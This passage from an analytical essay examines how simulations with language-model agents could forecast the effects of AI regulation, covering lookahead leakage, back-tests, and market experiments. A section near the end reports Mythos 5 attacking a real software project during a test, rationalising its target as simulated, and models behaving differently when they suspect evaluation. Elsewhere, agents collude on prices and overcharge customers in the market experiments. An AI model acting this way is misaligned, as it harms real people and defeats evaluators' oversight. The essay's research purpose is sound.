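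Paleka and colleagues also describe a leak that can occur without any later document. If researchers in 2025 ask a model whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the model can infer that the answer is no, because the researchers already know the result and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, many bills fail only when a session ends, so a bill that already has a final result halfway through the session has probably passed.

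Another solution is to train models only on text from before a given date. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, 2026) does this for each year from 2013 to 2024, and *DatedGPT* (2026) uses a similar series to measure how much knowledge from after the cutoff inflates results. Kelly's models have at most 4 billion parameters, so they would simulate AI companies rather poorly. They could serve as a comparison for a stronger model, but Zhang and Stadie warn that using too weak a comparison model can exaggerate leakage.

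### AI rules with measured effects

The studies most similar to PolicyCast do not compare simulations with measured effects either. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) predicts how members vote, with an F1 score of 0.793 according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* estimates how much policies reduce perceived rather than actual harm. A language model rewrites stories about AI harms as if certain policies were in force, and a model fitted to ratings by members of the public scores how severe the harm still seems.

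A few studies have measured what happened after real AI rules, and their results could serve as targets for a back-test. Italy blocked ChatGPT in April 2023 and lifted the ban later that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italian programmers with programmers in other European countries using

effect = change in Italy − change in the other countries

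This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all the countries equally. They found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50% for two business days. Their revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers over 36,000 users instead of 8,000 and finds no systematic change in experienced programmers' overall output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day. A simulation that predicted the original result would have passed a back-test against the 2023 estimate but failed one against the 2024 estimates. Back-tests should therefore use several estimates of an effect where they exist.

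The effects of US state laws on AI in elections would be harder to forecast. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) used detection software to measure AI content in the websites, posts and emails of 12,977 candidates. After adjusting for fixed differences between states and between years, they found that laws prohibiting deceptive AI content were associated with an overall difference close to zero and a modest reduction among federal candidates. They do not claim that the laws caused the reduction. Without these adjustments, the laws look counterproductive, because candidates in states with them used about 15% more AI content than those in states without them.

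A simulation whose agents comply with any rule because it is the law would probably predict a large drop. But these laws mostly cover only "materially deceptive" content, and campaigns rarely disclose even ordinary AI use. The researchers checked 505 posts with AI-generated images, and none of them disclosed it.

For AI companies, the most useful data are their model release dates. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and withholdings to regulation, mainly data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused any. The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

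Share prices can show what investors expect from a rule. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* finds that when the EU proposed the AI Act in April 2021, returns were higher for firms that combined a deeper EU presence with faster AI hiring. Researchers could test whether an agent playing an investor reproduces this reaction, but that would show whether it matches investors' expectations, not whether it can forecast the Act's effects.

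### A back-test that would measure effects

Election laws suit such a test because there are thousands of candidates and the states adopted their laws at different times. Researchers could give each agent a real candidate's party, funding and office, along with the text of the state's law and its penalties. The agents would decide how much AI content to use with and without the law, and the researchers would compare the difference with the law's measured effect.

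The language model's training should have ended before Gueorguieva and colleagues published their results in November 2026, and the agents should not have access to live search. As in the test of realism proposed earlier, the simulation should have to beat simpler forecasts. A forecast of no effect would be hard to beat, because the estimated effect for all candidates was −0.018 on the researchers' scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.059 to 0.023. The test could therefore show that a prediction of a large drop was wrong, but not whether a prediction of a small drop was more accurate than a prediction of no effect.

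Back-tests on other rules would therefore have to supply larger effects, preferably from rules unlike any in the data used to adjust the agents.

Predictions published before a rule takes effect avoid the leakage problem. As the AI Act's rules become enforceable, researchers could have agents predict which future AI models will reach the EU late, then compare delays in the EU with those in the UK, which has similar data protection law but is not subject to the Act. With only four companies, and no delays to public releases in the first five months of 2026, such a test might take years to produce a clear result.

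The main provisions of India's new data protection act take effect in 2026 and 2027, which will give researchers more firms to study. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes two ways to measure the provisions' effects. Researchers can compare Indian firms with similar firms in countries whose rules did not change. Once the government decides which large data holders face extra duties, researchers can also compare firms just above the threshold for those duties with firms just below it. A simulation could predict both differences in advance. Because AI tools are spreading through Indian firms at the same time, the foreign firms should have adopted the same tools without coming under the new law.

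## When the parties being governed are AI agents themselves

Some AI rules would apply to AI agents that buy, sell or negotiate on people's behalf. A government might require AI repair services to bill customers only for work they have done, or forbid AI pricing agents from looking up competitors' past prices. An experimenter can test such a rule by putting the models that companies already use into a simulated market. These models are a sample of the agents that the rule would govern, rather than stand-ins for people.

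When the governed parties are AI agents, the simulation doesn't have to resemble human behaviour. If GPT-5.1 cheats its customers more often than a human seller would, that is a finding about GPT-5.1. The experimenter can also test the same model under the old rule and the new one without it remembering the other test, whereas a person would remember the first rule when trying the second.

The simulated agents can still be unrepresentative of the agents a policy would govern. Companies give their agents particular instructions, memory and tools, and switch to newer models. An agent may also behave differently in a simulation if it identifies the situation as a possible test.

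### A rule that helped people but not agents

How people behave can be a poor guide to how AI agents behave, even in the same game. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) had GPT-5.1 play both sides of a market like car repair, where the expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs, and compared the results with a 2011 experiment on people.

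Each market has four experts and four customers and lasts 16 rounds. A customer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and gains 10 if the expert solves it. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A customer who stays away gets 1.6. Without a rule, an expert can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. The rule, called verifiability, makes experts charge for the treatment they provide.

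In theory the rule works because it lets customers compare profit margins. An expert who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 either way, so they have no reason to cheat. The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade each market achieved when customers couldn't recognise experts from earlier rounds. Zero means the market did no better than if nobody had traded, and 1 means it achieved all of the possible gain.

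| Players | No rule | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1, experts told to maximise their own payoff | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.1, experts told to care only about fairness | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.1, experts told to maximise the total payoff | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The rule more than doubled efficiency among people but cut it by four fifths among agents with no stated goal. The customer agents looked at prices and ignored margins, and the experts kept undertreating customers, so the rule could not work as the theory intends. It is less clear why the rule did so much harm. When customers could recognise experts, the rule still lowered efficiency among agents with no stated goal but raised it from 0.19 to 0.35 among self-interested ones.

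The experts' instructions mattered at least as much as the rule, and in a real market the experts' owners would write those instructions. Few owners would tell their experts to maximise the total payoff, because without the rule that instruction made experts lose money. Instructions mattered less under a stricter rule that made experts liable for solving the problem. In single-round markets with this rule, every customer took part, whatever goal the experts had.

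The best rule can also depend on the model. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four buyers and four sellers fixed values and costs and changed only the trading rule. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and can accept an existing offer or post their own. In bilateral bargaining, buyers and sellers are paired at random, each names a price, and they trade if the prices are compatible. The table gives the percentage of possible gains from trade that each model achieved, averaged over ten markets of five rounds.

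| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92 | 98 | 64 | 100 |
| Continuous double auction | 80 | 89 | 81 | 35 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54 | 57 | 33 | 81 |

A regulator choosing between the auction and bargaining would pick bargaining after testing Gemini and the auction after testing any of the others.

### How a new model can change the best rule

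If the best rule depends on the model, each new release could make the regulator's choice out of date. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) measured how often this happens, using about 80,000 games that 13 language models had already played for a benchmark.

The games come in three families. In bargaining, two players divide a sum that loses value with each round of delay. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller try to agree on a price. In persuasion, a seller who knows a product's quality tries to get a buyer to buy it. The regulator chooses the rules, such as whether players have private information, whether they can send messages and how many rounds they get. These choices give 8 possible sets of rules for bargaining, 12 for negotiation and 8 for persuasion.

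The regulator aims for either fairness or efficiency. In bargaining,

fairness = 1 − 4 × (Alice's share − 0.5)²

so an equal split scores 1 and a 60–40 split scores 0.96. Efficiency in bargaining is the part of the sum that remains after delays. In persuasion, fairness is the share of bad products that the buyer rejects, and efficiency is the share of good products that the buyer buys.

Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to play for them. Shapira and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibria of this choice, in which neither person can do better by switching models if the other doesn't switch. A regulator compares the equilibria under each set of rules and picks the rules with the best score. The researchers then added another model to the options and repeated the calculation.

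In one bargaining example, the regulator wants fairness, four models are available, and Alice releases a fifth, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| | Alice's model | Bob's model | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After the release, old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.976 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
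| After the release, new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Under the old rules, Alice would use the new model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and fairness would fall, so the regulator switches to rules under which each side knows how much the other loses from delay. Nobody uses Gemini 1.5 Pro under those rules, but its release still makes Alice better off and Bob worse off. Shapira and colleagues call this a "Poisoned Apple". Keeping the old rules would not have protected Bob, who would have ended up with only 0.40.

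The researchers examined every possible release, 53,079 for each combination of game family and goal. After 43% to 53% of releases, the old rules were no longer the best. Releases often improved the outcome when the regulator's goal was efficiency, but often worsened it when the goal was fairness. Many releases helped one player and hurt the other, and up to about 30% of these were Poisoned Apples.

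Letting the regulator ban one model made Poisoned Apples more common. Their share of such cases rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining and from 12.8% to 23.3% in negotiation, both with a fairness goal, and from 18.3% to 35.7% in persuasion with an efficiency goal. This power can't lower the regulator's own score, because the regulator can always ban nothing. But it gives the regulator more combinations of rules and bans to choose from, so a release is more likely to change which one is best. The effect shrank once the regulator could ban many models.

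I find the mechanism convincing but would not rely on the exact rates. The data contain on average about 17 games for each pair of models under each set of rules, so chance could decide which of two similar rules does better. The 53,079 releases also reuse the same 13 models, all from 2024 or early 2025. A real regulator would be very unlikely to rewrite its rules to raise fairness from 0.976 to 0.990.

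### Rules change which agents people use

A different form of the Lucas critique applies here. A regulator can measure how each model behaves under a new rule, but the rule may also change which models people use. In the bargaining example, Alice and Bob both switch models when the rules change.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 80% of AI sellers run on model A and 20% on model B, and a test gives these rates of overcharging:

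| | Model A | Model B | All sellers, if they keep their models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| New rule | 5% | 40% | 12% |

The new rule reduces overcharging by both models, to 5% for model A and 40% for model B. But if it also makes model A less profitable, and half of all sellers end up with model B, overall overcharging rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%. The test would then have forecast a fall in overcharging when it actually rose, even though every measurement was correct. Developers can add to the problem by training their next model to earn more under the new rule.

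Sellers can also change how they use a model without changing the model itself. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied two sellers of identical products whose customers all buy from the cheaper one. Competition should push prices close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period kept prices well above cost when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and updated a plan for random pricing only every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices. A regulator who tested only the second design might see no need for a rule, while sellers would have a reason to choose the first. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors have to examine more than the model and its prompt.

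Telling agents about a rule may achieve little if nobody enforces it. In Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues' *Institutional AI* (2026), pairs of agents decided how much of several products to supply, and could raise prices by dividing the market between them. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions: no rule, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and a published schedule of penalties enforced by a program. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without a rule and 5.6% with enforcement, while the written ban brought no reliable improvement. Both the penalties and the measure of collusion rely on market outcomes, so agents may partly have learned to avoid the signs of collusion that the program detects. Owners also could not replace an agent that had become less profitable, as they might well do in a real market.

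### When a model takes the scenario for a test

A model may recognise that a simulated market isn't real. Erlei and Meub even asked their agents to pretend to be participants in an experiment, an instruction no company would give an agent that handles its sales.

A cybersecurity incident provides evidence that such beliefs matter. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project that was not part of the test. The incident caused no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that the model often argued, on weak grounds, that the person it was targeting was simulated. In replays, it often went ahead even in situations where it said, when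 asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. For a regulator, asking a model what it would do therefore can't replace testing its behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that can distort a test. A model may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it believes nobody will be harmed, and it may behave better if it thinks somebody is checking its conduct. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that the scenario was a test of their conduct, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

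These results come from cybersecurity exercises, and agents that sell car repairs may be less suspicious. The main danger for a policy comparison is that agents suspect a test more often under one rule than under the other. Suppose that agents overcharge 40% of customers in ordinary use under either rule, but only 10% when they suspect a test. If 10% of agents suspect a test under the old rule, the average overcharging rate across all agents is 37%. If the prompt for the new rule describes inspections and fines, and 60% of agents now suspect a test, the average falls to 22%. The simulation would then show a reduction of 15 percentage points, even though the new rule has no effect in ordinary use.

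Experimenters can look for suspicion of a test by comparing how often agents mention one under each rule and by asking them afterwards, though models don't always reveal a suspicion in their reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but named alignment testing as a purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked later. A better check is to compare simulated transactions with records of real ones under the current rule.

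### What a regulator could learn, and for how long

Misconduct in a test is more informative than good behaviour, because a model may behave well only because it has noticed the test. If a widely used model overcharges customers under a draft rule, the regulator has found a weakness to fix, even without knowing how often the overcharging will occur in practice. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, since models have mistaken real situations for simulations.

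A regulator can also compare rules, but only for the models it has tested, with the instructions, memory and competitors they have in real use. Similar models aren't a safe substitute. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let pairs of agents exchange non-binding messages in repeated games. The messages lowered the rate at which agents changed their action between rounds by 83 percentage points for one small open model and by 8 points for another of about the same size. The regulator would therefore need to know which models companies use and how those models are set up, and might have to require large platforms to disclose this.

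Such results can become outdated within months. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, and by October AISI had tested the successor that hardly ever attempted the attack. If each major release had a 50% chance of changing which rule is best, as in the study by Shapira and colleagues, the original choice would remain the best through three releases about one time in eight. Companies can also update a model without renaming it, so a regulator should repeat its tests at regular intervals as well as after each major release.

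No legislature can change a law that often. It makes more sense to look for a rule that works reasonably well with every model in use, even if it is not the best for each. In Chupilkin's experiment, the call market was the best of the five rules for three models and the second best for the fourth. A new model could still be an exception, but a rule that has worked with several models is a safer choice than one fitted to the current market leader.

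To predict the effect on a whole market, the regulator also needs evidence about how people will choose and instruct their agents under the new rule. An online marketplace could provide some by applying the rule to randomly chosen product categories for several months. Sellers would need time to change their models and prompts, so a trial of only a few days would mostly measure the agents they already had.
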